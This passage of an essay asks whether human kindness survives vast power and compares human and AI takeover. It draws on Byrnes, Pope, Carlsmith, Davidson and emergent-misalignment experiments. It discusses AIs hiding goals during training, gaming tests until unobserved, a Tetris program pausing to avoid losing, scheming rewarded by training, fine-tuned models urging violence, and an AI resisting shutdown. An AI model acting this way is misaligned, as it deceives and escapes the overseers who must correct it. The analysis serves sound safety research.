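Glaucon's agreement has a modern counterpart in game theory, the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two farmers each choose every year whether to help with the other's harvest. If both help, each gets *R*. If neither does, each gets *P*. If only one helps, the helper gets *S* and the other gets *T*. Because *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, each farmer does better in any single year by not helping, whatever the other does.

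Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. It is lower if the farmers are impatient or may never meet again. Suppose each helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Helping every year is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* every year after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Comparing the two totals, helping is at least as good when

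δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Two farmers who care only about their own harvests will help each other if they value next year at least half as much as this year.

*P* is in the formula because a cheated farmer can stop helping. If the stronger farmer could force the weaker one to go on helping, she would get *T* every year, and no amount of patience would make her prefer *R*. But cooperation can fail even while the weaker farmer can still retaliate. Let P′ be what the stronger farmer gets each year after he has retaliated as hard as he can. If P′ rises from 1 to 2.9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. Once P′ reaches 3, no δ below 1 is enough, because she gets as much from open conflict as from cooperation. She could reach this point with much less than vast power.

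Suppose instead that a farmer cares about her neighbour and counts his payoff at *w* times her own, with S = 0. Exploiting him is worth 5 to her each year, and helping him is worth 3 + 3w, so she helps if *w* is at least two-thirds. This condition depends on the size of the temptation but not on his ability to retaliate. If exploiting him brought her 50, she would have to care about him nearly 16 times as much as about herself.

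The repeated game may well explain why kindness evolved, but kindness need not disappear when people no longer need partners. The reason a disposition evolved can differ from a person's reason for acting on it. Similarly, aspartame tastes sweet although it supplies hardly any energy. Whether kindness would persist in the same way depends on what the brain rewards.

Some researchers would rather avoid that question by making AIs cautious instead of kind. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, citing William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggested training AIs to be so averse to risk that they would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. For example, suppose resources *x* are worth 1 − e^(−x) to an AI, so even the whole universe is worth no more than 1. A guaranteed payment of x = 1 is worth about 0.63. If a failed takeover would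 leave the AI with nothing, it would prefer the payment to any attempt with less than a 63 percent chance of success.

Byrnes objected that an AI acting freely in the world could take what it wanted without risk, so people's offers would be worth nothing to it. The commenter thought people could give such an AI direct control over its payments, which would make cooperation at least as safe as rebellion. For Byrnes, an AI in that position has already escaped, and what happens to people depends on whatever else it wants. His objection and the farmers' threshold both rest on the idea that the value of a bargain depends on the weaker side's ability to withhold something.

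### Sympathy and approval

In Byrnes's theory, a single brain circuit that responds to other people's feelings produces Sympathy Reward, Approval Reward and their opposites for enemies. The kind of reward depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

A rough formula for the sympathetic half of the account in *Social drives 1* is

reward = f × a × u,

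where *u* is how good the other person seems to feel and *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. The third factor, *a*, is the bodily arousal that the other person causes, which roughly tracks how important that person seems.

The formula doesn't require the other person to be able to hit back, but vast power could still affect it. The neighbour used to care about her friends' moods partly because she relied on those friends. Once nobody could affect her life, everyone might seem unimportant to her, and *a* would shrink. She could then lose most of her sympathy without becoming hostile. Power could also change *f*, since Byrnes suspects that the brain moves people towards "enemy" when they make one's life worse, as anyone who opposes a ruler's plans does. These are guesses based on a conjecture, and Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists have not yet found the cells his theory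 requires. If he is right, the designers of a brain-like AGI could prevent the change in *f* by fixing it above zero. He doesn't think such an AGI would be too soft on bullies, since it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

If sympathy survived, it would also be dangerous. Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward alone makes an agent want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, whatever they prefer. A superintelligence with only this motive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. People have a weak version of the same motive. *Social drives 1* gives the examples of slipping antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drinks and, historically, of lobotomies. A person may also want for others what she would enjoy in their place, especially if she doesn't pay them much attention.

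Byrnes thinks people mostly resist this pull because of Approval Reward, which leads them to respect other people's wishes and take pride in doing so. If so, sympathy alone would not make the neighbour safe with vast power. She would also need Approval Reward, which seems the motive most likely to depend on living among equals, since it begins with caring what other people think.

Approval Reward is strongest when someone you like is present and paying attention to you. But according to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, it probably fires thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is around. A person saving up for a car imagines what her friends would think of her self-discipline and feels a little pride now. Byrnes says this is why saving is seldom just something unpleasant people do for a later benefit.

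Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be *noticed* following the rules, even if the owner hoped to teach it to value rule-following itself. That desire would give it no reason to follow the rules in private. Human Approval Reward works differently because your brain's reward function responds to thoughts your friends can't see, so a dishonest plan can trigger a negative reward while you are still making it.

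In the shopkeeper model, the owner's button produces only p × c, while Approval Reward can also contribute to *v*, but Approval Reward doesn't determine what *v* is an aversion to. People absorb the standards of whomever they admire, so the same mechanism can make one person proud of being honest and another proud of being ruthless. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. How the neighbour behaved once she was stronger than everyone would depend largely on whom she still admired.

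### Byrnes's dialogue

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether motives like these would survive an extreme imbalance of power. *Notes on technical alignment* presents the arguments as a conversation between a pessimist on one of his shoulders and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly want prestige. A superintelligence that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human can now. The pessimist's other example is Byrnes himself, who is unusually scrupulous about honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies that it could not plausibly be caught telling, and then nothing would deter it. On this view, Approval Reward can produce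 some cooperation among people who can catch and shame each other, but it will not make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist agrees that Approval Reward produces some desires of this kind but says it also produces pride in one's own virtues. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, another of Byrnes's posts, gives the example of people who are proud to act as Jesus or an admired cartoon character would want. Someone with this motive has no reason to seize power over the admired figure or manipulate him. A cartoon character, for instance, can't be brainwashed into liking anyone, because he doesn't exist. The pessimist mentions that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, but the optimist dismisses the point.

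The joke points to a serious difficulty. An imagined judge can't be bribed, but the person imagining him decides what he thinks. A ruler who wants to crush a rebellion may come to imagine that Jesus approves, whereas a real priest could disagree with her. A reader of Byrnes's work similarly questioned what would tie imagined approval to reality, and added that the people he knew of in philosophy and long-term strategy seemed to want the approval of living people.

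Byrnes's pessimist holds the same view. Pride may be enough for a while, but in the long run people need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. On this view, people's behavior tends to deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist doubts that power corrupts so reliably and cites Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, who the optimist says had a great deal of power for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". The example is weak evidence. Lee had to win elections and deal with much stronger countries, so his power was far from vast, as the optimist partly concedes. His governments also held political opponents without trial, some for many years, and he won defamation suits against others. Making Singapore rich and orderly, which an admirer might cite in his defense, doesn't show that he was kind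 to people who got in his way. At most, the case suggests that long years of great power don't always destroy a person's judgment.

The optimist then suggests that even if people need real contact to stay decent, researchers could find out why. The need might come from a setting in the brain's learning process that designers could change in an AGI. The pessimist thinks the reasons are too fundamental for that.

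The optimist's best argument is a different explanation of Byrnes's fear of getting caught in a lie. Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. But he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even when he knows the person will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he were only trying to avoid other people's displeasure, he should worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of failing to live up to his image of himself as honest and correct, most of all in public but also in private.

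This is a good test because it separates two motives that usually lead to the same conduct. But it relies on Byrnes's own introspection, and he says he is more neurotic than most people. A commenter also replied on the pessimist's behalf that someone who confidently disagrees with his peers may expect them to eventually agree with him, so he might still fear their disapproval in the long run.

Whichever of them is right about Byrnes, fear of getting caught can't be the basis for trusting a superintelligence. As the optimist says, a ruthless AGI with this fear would wait until it had a really good plan. Byrnes concludes that some virtue-like motives are robust to extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic" and they arise only in a certain kind of setup.

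### Where the pride comes from

Byrnes describes two routes by which a person comes to be proud of a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, the people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their approval. On the *desire-first* route, Bob already loves drinking wine. He warms to other wine enthusiasts, comes to admire them, and is then proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

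The person-first route is a risky way to teach an AGI honesty. If an AGI learns by winning the approval of a man named Hugh, only some of the things he approves of will involve honesty, but all of them will involve his approval. The AGI will probably learn to make a good impression on him. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is also easier to learn than honesty, because it predicts how people will react. With enough power, such an AGI could use any means to get Hugh's approval.

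He therefore prefers the desire-first route. In his example, people are born disliking confusion and enjoying understanding, and he believes this can grow into pride in being honest and clear with others. He explains his own scruples this way. The starting point doesn't depend on equal power, since even an emperor can be confused. But it isn't kindness, and a tyrant could be scrupulously honest with the people he harms.

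Byrnes says compassion can also become a source of pride this way, because everyone learns from experience that it helps to have compassionate people around, and so comes to admire compassion. But this starting point looks less secure, since learning that lesson depends on sometimes needing help. The child emperor, who never needed anyone's mercy, would have had less chance to learn it. On this account, the commenter who objected to Turner and Pope was probably right to worry about a person who had held all the power from birth, though someone who became powerful late in life might keep the pride she had already formed.

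Byrnes is unsure of the details. He once thought that people wish to share a private delight because they mistakenly assume others enjoy the same things. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct that mistake, and might then lose the wish to share. He now leans towards an explanation in which one thought spills over into another without any false belief, which would be more likely to last. His pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on such a convoluted mechanism when a mind is about to gain unprecedented power and the ability to modify itself. His optimist is encouraged that studying humans produced an idea nobody would otherwise have had, and hopes that a simpler principle underlies it.

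### Power over the norms themselves

Even an AGI that sincerely respected people's norms could undermine them. Byrnes's pessimist imagines one that wants everyone to be blissful and wants to follow society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but over the years its influence shifts the norms towards accepting heroin. It might do this without planning to, much as human cultures change without anyone directing them.

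The optimist answers that respect for norms needn't be short-sighted. An AGI that cared about being a good influence would notice the pattern in its own behaviour and object to it. Cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single superintelligence could look ahead. Vast power might help here, since it would let a good agent prevent changes that a crowd of good people could not. The pessimist replies that the AGI would still face trade-offs between behaving well now and bringing about a better future, and the optimist has given no reason to think it would balance them correctly.

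The optimist then argues that there should be some strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding the AGI's other motives. If it were overwhelmingly strong, the AGI would pursue bliss at any cost, and if it were negligible, it would have no effect, so the right strength should lie somewhere in between. The pessimist grudgingly agrees but points out that nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not hopeless in principle but could well defeat the plan in practice. The right strength may also depend on how much power the agent has. A person who balances sympathy with respect when she can only give advice might lose that balance if she could put the whole town on the drug by herself.

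### The visceral reaction updating dilemma

The pessimist's deeper reason for thinking that people need real contact is what Byrnes calls the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. Suppose an agent keeps getting signals about which things are good or honest and which are not, as a person might from friends' reactions. These signals shape the agent's gut reactions, which in turn shape what it wants. As the world changes, the agent can either keep learning from the signals or stop, and both choices cause problems.

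If it keeps learning, the signals it learns from will eventually stop indicating what they were supposed to. The neighbour has always learned from people's smiles whether she has helped them. Once she has vast power, they may smile because they are afraid of her, and if she keeps trusting their smiles, she will come to believe that frightening people helps them. She could also invent something that produces smiles directly.

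If she stops learning, her gut reactions stay the same while her understanding of the world changes. She learned what "helping" meant when it involved lending money or sitting with the sick. That may give her little guidance when she can copy minds or redesign a town's economy in an afternoon, and the wrong things may trigger her old reactions.

Byrnes finds both choices intuitively unacceptable. For a while he kept rejecting one approach because of one half of the dilemma and the next because of the other. He now regards the dilemma as unavoidable, and as one that would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could build AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continuing to learn, which is what people already do. He would also trust an AGI to look ahead and protect the values that matter to it.

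His favoured plan is an AGI that thinks about the dangers of superintelligence and tells people its conclusions. This would postpone some of the difficulty, because the AGI could start work before new technology had transformed the world. But he thinks hard philosophical reasoning can disrupt a mind's concepts even without new technology, so the plan would not postpone all of it.

Continued learning works as well as it does for humans partly because their friends can object and they need those friends enough to listen. Someone with vast power could still keep people around her who would object, but only for as long as she wanted to hear from them.

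## Compared with which baseline

Whether human values count as generalizing well also depends on the baseline. Participants in this debate have used at least six, often without saying which. The table applies these six to a man who grew up with dogs, loves them, and has no children.

| Baseline | What it asks about the dog lover | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive fitness | Does he leave as many descendants as he could? | No |
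| The inborn reward that trained him | Does he pursue whatever would stimulate his reward circuitry most? | Mostly not |
| A mind drawn at random | Is he kinder than such a mind would be? | It depends on how one draws |
| A brain-like AGI without social rewards | Is he kinder than a capable planner that nothing ever rewarded for caring? | Almost certainly, if Byrnes is right |
| An AI trained by current methods | Does his kindness survive change more often than a language model's good conduct? | Nobody has measured both in the same way |
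| An ideal agent | Would he use vast power as well as any mind could? | Surely not |

### Fitness and inborn reward

Compared with what evolution selected for, the dog lover is a failure, because he gives dogs resources that could have gone to children. Pope gives this comparison very little weight. In a forum comment, he estimated how much weight different kinds of evidence should get in predicting the goals that training produces. He gave about 66 percent to the way individual people learn their values, 4 percent to the way evolution produced human values, and 30 percent to everything else, including economics, game theory and current results in machine learning. He said he had not thought deeply about the figures.

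One of Pope's reasons is that evolution never acted directly on anyone's goals. Once we know the man's inborn rewards, how he learns and his surroundings, knowing what evolution selected for adds nothing to our explanation of why he loves dogs. Pope also points out that billions of people have learned values from somewhat different rewards and experiences, whereas the human species evolved only once. He grants that these people cover a small part of the possible ways to learn. They all have human brains, so they are far from billions of independent tests.

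The man's values are closer to inborn reward, but he doesn't maximize that either. Pope expects most people to refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuitry as strongly as possible and kill everyone else. He counts this refusal as a failure to maximize reward and welcomes it, because a powerful AI that pursued reward in every environment would probably seize control of its own reward signal. He claims only that the relation between rewards and values is predictable. Someone who enjoyed dogs as a boy probably won't want a future without them, and Pope thinks more power wouldn't change that, although many people might ruin themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds.

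A commenter drew a darker lesson, that robust values are good for the person who has them but good for others only if the values themselves are good. The commenter's example was a hypothetical gay teenager in a town that punishes him whenever he shows whom he loves. He learns to pass as straight and leaves when he can. Most of us would be glad that the town failed to change him. But in the comparison with AI, the town corresponds to the developers, and an AI that hides its goals during training and acts on them later is one of the things alignment researchers fear most.

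### Three hundred million people

In the online discussion where Pope claimed that the vast majority of people would not destroy the world, one participant claimed to know somebody who would. The participant reasoned that either this was a remarkable coincidence or there were at least millions of such people, possibly hundreds of millions.

Pope thought the true number was far smaller, but he was willing to suppose it was 300 million. Even then, over 95 percent of people would leave humanity alive. He asked readers to imagine an alignment method that researchers had tested billions of times on human-level AGIs. If it produced values compatible with humanity's survival more than 95 percent of the time, he said, it would be "a pretty promising scheme". The other participant agreed that this success rate would be fantastic.

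This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs will destroy the world by default. If destruction is otherwise near-certain, a process that avoids it 95 times in 100 deserves close study. But only the imaginary method is tested billions of times. Billions of people have lived, but none of them has had vast power, so the 300 million is a guess extrapolated from the people one person knows.

The discussion also included objections to the comparison itself. One participant said that people already destroy what lies in their way. They cut down rainforests without hating them, and "destroying the world" is a self-centred name for doing the same to humans. Forests still exist, but the participant wondered whether people had chosen to keep them or just hadn't cut them down yet. With sufficiently advanced technology, it might be most efficient to turn everything into computers and simulate happy animals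 for animal lovers and scenery for people who enjoy it. Any detail that nobody cared about, such as the insides of the plants, would be lost.

Pope answered that he was talking about individuals, and that an economy can do things that none of the people in it want. He was worried about a single AI, the first one capable of a "hard takeoff" (a very fast rise to overwhelming ability), so he considered single humans the right comparison. When someone asked why one AI should resemble one human, he said that reinforcement learning in AIs differs less from human learning than many people assume.

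If one AI takes over, that is a reasonable answer. If thousands of AIs from competing companies end up running the economy, the forests become relevant again, because decent individual values may not prevent a bad collective result. Even one person with vast power could fail to preserve things he never noticed. The dog lover, for example, might rebuild the countryside beautifully for dogs and walkers and leave no room for beetles.

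The participant with the dangerous acquaintance had the related worry that most people would destroy the world if it conflicted with their strongest values. They would do it as a side effect of what they felt they had to do, not for fun. A ruler who goes ahead with a project she knows will kill everyone has shown how little she values them, so a count of people who would destroy the world has to include her.

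The participant who brought up the forests also accepted that machine learning might give AIs a jumble of instincts, as people have, instead of a single goal. But the participant argued that such an AI would be like another evolved species, not like a human, and that when species with different preferences differ greatly in power, the weaker one often goes extinct. Pope said he had started from a similar assumption but changed his mind after trying to work out how the competing values inside one learner would bargain with each other, because a startling share of people's moral intuitions seemed to follow from such bargaining. He also expected AGIs to learn from human-produced data, and in deep learning the data usually matter more than the details of the design. The participant replied that language models reproduce social behaviour as it appears in text, and would surely behave very differently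 from people in unfamiliar situations.

Pope's idea about bargaining was a sketch, and he presented it as one. His point about data has more evidence behind it, since companies do train language models mainly on human writing, but it only supports comparing humans with AI trained that way.

### Who gains the power

Three hundred million people are 3.75 percent of a world population of eight billion. That is the chance that a person drawn at random would destroy the world, and nobody expects a lottery to decide who gains vast power. Let *p* be the share of would-be destroyers in the population, and suppose they are *k* times as likely as other people to end up with the power. Their share among those who gain it is then

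kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With *p* = 0.0375 and *k* = 10, this is about 28 percent, and it rises to 50 percent when *k* is about 26. Nobody knows *k* for a kind of power that nobody has held, so we can infer very little about the outcome from Pope's 95 percent.

A commenter in a later discussion thought that sociopaths were over-represented among the powerful but that the odds of a good outcome were still fairly good. The commenter argued that even the most powerful people in history have feared losing their power and dying, whereas someone with an obedient superintelligence could tell it to make life better for everyone while giving up almost nothing. Such a person would only need to be slightly more inclined to help than to harm. This is a reason to think that *p* is small for people who already have vast power, even if *k* is large. It does not cover sadists, as the commenter admitted, or a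 ruler whose idea of a better life is one that others would hate.

The risk of disaster grows with the number of people who hold power. If ten people drawn at random held it one after another, and each decided independently, the chance that none would destroy the world is 0.9625¹⁰, or about 68 percent. After eighteen people it is about one half. If the tenfold over-representation applied to each of the ten, that chance would be about 4 percent. Real successors would not be independent, since rulers often choose people like themselves, which would make runs of good rulers and runs of bad rulers both more likely.

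The arithmetic differs for AIs in two ways. First, a company that trains one model and runs a million copies has made only one draw, because all the copies start with the same values. Second, researchers can test AIs and discard the bad ones, whereas among humans, bad candidates may be more likely to gain vast power. If 3.75 percent of AIs were destroyers, and a test caught nine in ten of them while rejecting no good ones, about 0.4 percent of the AIs that passed would be destroyers. But a capable AI with bad values might recognize the test and behave well until it was over.

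Pope called his imaginary method promising, which is a weaker claim than calling it safe. By his figures, giving vast power to one random person would cause 300 million deaths in expectation, or 3.75 percent of eight billion. An alignment researcher should be delighted by the method but refuse to use it, because the expected death toll is so high.

### A random mind and a ruthless one

People might look better when compared with minds in general. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes imagines an optimist who sees no reason to expect a randomly picked mind to be a ruthless sociopath. Byrnes agrees that a random *thing* almost certainly isn't one, because it is probably something like a clod of dirt, but he asks how anyone would pick a random mind. The optimist replies that nearly none of the minds we have met, which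 are all humans or language models, are ruthless.

The verdict depends on how the random mind is drawn. A draw from living humans gives Pope's 3.75 percent, or whatever the true figure is. A draw from all possible computer programs would usually give one that does nothing coherent. If we draw from all the goals a brilliant planner could have, as Yudkowsky tends to in his arguments, most of them have no place for people. Companies don't make AIs in any of these ways, so they learn very little from "better than a random mind."

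Byrnes prefers to ask what would explain an AI's abilities. An AI that could run an innovative company for years, or invent a new branch of science, would not succeed by acting at random. He thinks the only two explanations that work in practice are imitation of humans and *consequentialism*, which here means that the AI has goals about the future and searches for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes says they are ruthless unless programmers make a deliberate effort to prevent it. For example, they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

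Byrnes's evidence includes the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier post of his, adds a thought experiment in which you see a man named Ahmed queue for a few minutes and get ice cream. If you had no social drives, you would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, which would matter to you only if you already liked ice cream. Watching Ahmed queue would no more make you want to join him than watching a waterfall would make you want to jump off the cliff. If you learned that he was sad, that would be just another fact about him. Most people, though, would feel sorry for Ahmed, want to fit in with him, or look down on him. Byrnes thinks these reactions come so naturally that people mistake their absence for an anomaly, when any learner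 would lack them unless its rewards produced them.

Byrnes could therefore agree that human values generalize very well compared with those of a brain-like AGI without social rewards. But nobody has built such an AGI. The Tetris program's indifference to people is weak evidence about a learner that spends years among them, because the program had nobody to care about.

Pope disagreed with Byrnes's picture long before the 2026 post. He thought that rewarding an AI for helping people during training might be enough to make it want to help them. He also argued that the way human values form can't depend delicately on the exact set of inborn rewards. People who are blind from birth miss every reward that depends on sight, and their visual cortex is used for other tasks, yet they have ordinary human values. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a special way to compensate, because blindness was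 such a severe handicap. This is good evidence that human values aren't extremely sensitive to changes in the inborn rewards. But blind children still have social rewards, which are the ones that matter in Byrnes's theory, and the example of sociopaths suggests that people who lack the usual social drives can turn out very differently.

### AIs trained by current methods

Byrnes doesn't think that today's language models are secretly ruthless. Developers first train a model to predict human text, and it then writes what it predicts. Kindness in human text is seldom part of a plot, so the model's imitation of it usually isn't either. Byrnes estimates that imitation explains about 99 percent of what such models can do. In his made-up example, a model's chance of producing a hard proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 percent through prediction alone, and to 30 percent after all later training. Prediction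 supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, which is closer to 95 percent but still most of the improvement.

Byrnes is less comfortable with the later training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of a model's tendencies are lasting kindness, 5 percent are kindness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and 45 percent are rude or incoherent. Developers then reward answers that people like. This removes the 45 percent but leaves the two kinds of kindness in the same ten-to-one ratio, because they look the same. The model ends up with about 91 percent lasting kindness and 9 percent treacherous kindness. The next stage rewards success at tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems. Byrnes expects this to favour scheming, since lying and cheating sometimes succeed.

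A commenter on the 2026 post objected that reward for success already makes up a growing share of language model training. Byrnes had said that more of it should increase our concern, so the objection weakens his confidence in current models more than his argument about future ones. He thinks that any superintelligence must get its abilities from consequentialism, whether it is a modified language model or something new. The commenter asked why an AI couldn't imitate the way humans invent things, along with their social instincts. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate Joe, and can imitate Joe after he has studied a new branch of mathematics for a month, but can't imitate the learning that happened during that month. His case for ruthlessness in very capable language models depends on language models having this limit, or on developers overcoming it with methods that make the models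 ruthless.

Carlsmith finds the record so far more reassuring. Fairly basic training has led AIs to behave well, and this behavior carries over fairly well, though not perfectly, to inputs at least somewhat unlike those in training. He complains that pessimists count each bizarre failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many situations in which models behave well as evidence that it is easy. He suggests that one reason for the good behavior is that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text very early, so later training can attach motives to them. Natural selection could not give humans the motive to pursue genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept.

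Carlsmith says it is too early for casual comfort, and he expects Yudkowsky and Soares to say that the most important generalization will be of a different kind. A model that stays polite to a million new customers has passed a broad test, but the test didn't include a chance to take over the world.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments that began in 2025 show how quickly a model's good conduct can change. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that behaved well, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

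According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect did not appear in the controls, where the training code was secure, or was insecure but the request presented it as educational. So insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give a user dangerous code without warning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on bad advice produced broad misalignment in every subject they tried, while training on good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. Models without safety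 training were affected to a similar degree, so the misalignment was not only due to a loss of safety training.

The researchers then examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into features that people can often interpret. Ten of the 2.1 million features had a strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed the bad behaviour. Further training on just 200 good examples completely reversed the effect of the insecure code, so good behaviour spread as readily as bad behaviour had.

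Later findings are more mixed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by strengthening single features. They traced the features to stories of villains and domination in a sample of a million web documents. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data instead. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 percent) counted as misaligned. After training on scatological material, 47 of 1,039 did (4.52 percent). They cite a rate of 4.01 percent after training on deliberately bad code. If harmless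 data can have about as much effect, the malice of the training examples can't be the whole explanation.

The largest comparison also shows why the baseline matters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data, and compared each model with itself before the extra training. If *r* is the rate of a bad behaviour before and *r′* the rate after, their score is

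Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been incompetent ones. Qwen has an unusual design, and the training method may have left much of it untouched.

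Gemma-4-31B looked safe on average, at 0.079, but scored 0.425 for deception. A model that deceived in 60 percent of test cases before training would get that score if it deceived in 77 percent afterward. The usual test, in which a judge rates answers to eight of Betley's questions, misses much of this. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on those questions, though it had increased discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might change some of these numbers.

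Carlsmith's evidence concerns models that meet new situations with their learned values intact, while emergent misalignment appears after further training. A model that behaves well with new customers is like the kind neighbour after she moves to another town. Betley's model is closer to a person who has taken a new job in a corrupt office. We might doubt that a month of writing careless code would lead a decent programmer to recommend bank robbery, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on people.

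The percentages also count different things. Pope's 95 percent is a share of minds, each making one high-stakes choice, while a misalignment rate is a share of answers. A model that gives a malicious answer 5 percent of the time will almost certainly give at least one malicious answer in 100 independent tries, because the chance of giving none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 percent. But a malicious answer, such as recommending a bank robbery, is far less serious than destroying the world.

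### Human takeover and AI takeover

Pope asked how many people would misuse vast power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether an AI would misuse it less. He called his answer a rough research note and leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a random person does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from selfish behaviour that others don't notice. Developers can try to reward only good conduct in AIs, and they can watch an AI's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than a society can watch its members. But Davidson concedes that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AIs for fooling them.

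But we should compare the humans and AIs that would take over, not a random person and a random AI. An AI that took over would be one whose training had failed. Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs on a scale where higher is better, and the scores are normally distributed. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, because we know less about how they will turn out. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. The AIs that take over therefore have worse values than the humans who do, even though AIs have better values on average.

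Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then says its cutoff is misleading, because whether a mind seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control and still succeed in making it care about human welfare, so an AI takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values.

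He expects the people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and he worries about sadism and revenge, which seem less likely in an AI. He also thinks a human ruler would make more disastrous mistakes, although one who followed AI advice might avoid them. In favour of humans, he notes that a person who had secured total power and great wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

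Davidson's case depends on what kind of AI takes over. He assumes that AIs will care about things humans recognize, mostly because the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs would learn. He admits that his optimism extrapolates from models trained largely to be helpful, harmless and honest. Future models may spend most of their later training on automated tasks, which could teach them to finish work on time and avoid anything unnecessary. An AI with those drives might fill the future with efficient work of no value to anyone. Byrnes's brain-like AGI without social rewards would never have learned kindness by imitation, so Davidson's reasons for expecting AIs to be nicer would not apply to it.

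One commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that several researchers had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also thought readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse on average", though Davidson does lean toward the stronger claim. Neither side has data on takeovers, so they disagree about how to weigh familiar human vices against unfamiliar AI goals.

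### An ideal agent

Human values look worst when the baseline is a mind that would use vast power perfectly. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a *sovereign*. It would want exactly what people would want if they had thought everything through, so they could safely let it run the future without ever correcting it. Hardly anyone would trust the dog lover, or even the kind neighbour, with that much power.

Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a sovereign, but he doesn't think developers should try to build one. Even a benevolent sovereign takes over the world, and he doubts that handing control to a perfect dictator is clearly the best result. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and let people switch them off or change their values.

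Humans don't meet that standard either. As Carlsmith notes, they resist death and brainwashing and don't share exactly the same values, yet they aren't currently trying to kill everyone. A faithful copy of the kind neighbour might therefore be a good colleague. She might still fail as a sovereign, because she could make terrible mistakes if she ran the world, and as an obedient assistant, because she would fight anyone who tried to switch her off.

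## Judged by whose standards

When someone's values change, people who agree on every fact about her can still disagree about whether the change was for the better. They could judge it by at least five standards: her values before the change, her values after it, the values she would hold after ideal reflection, the values of the people she affects, and a moral truth that doesn't depend on what any of them thinks. These standards often lead to different conclusions, so anyone who claims that human values generalize well has to choose among them.

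### The planter's son

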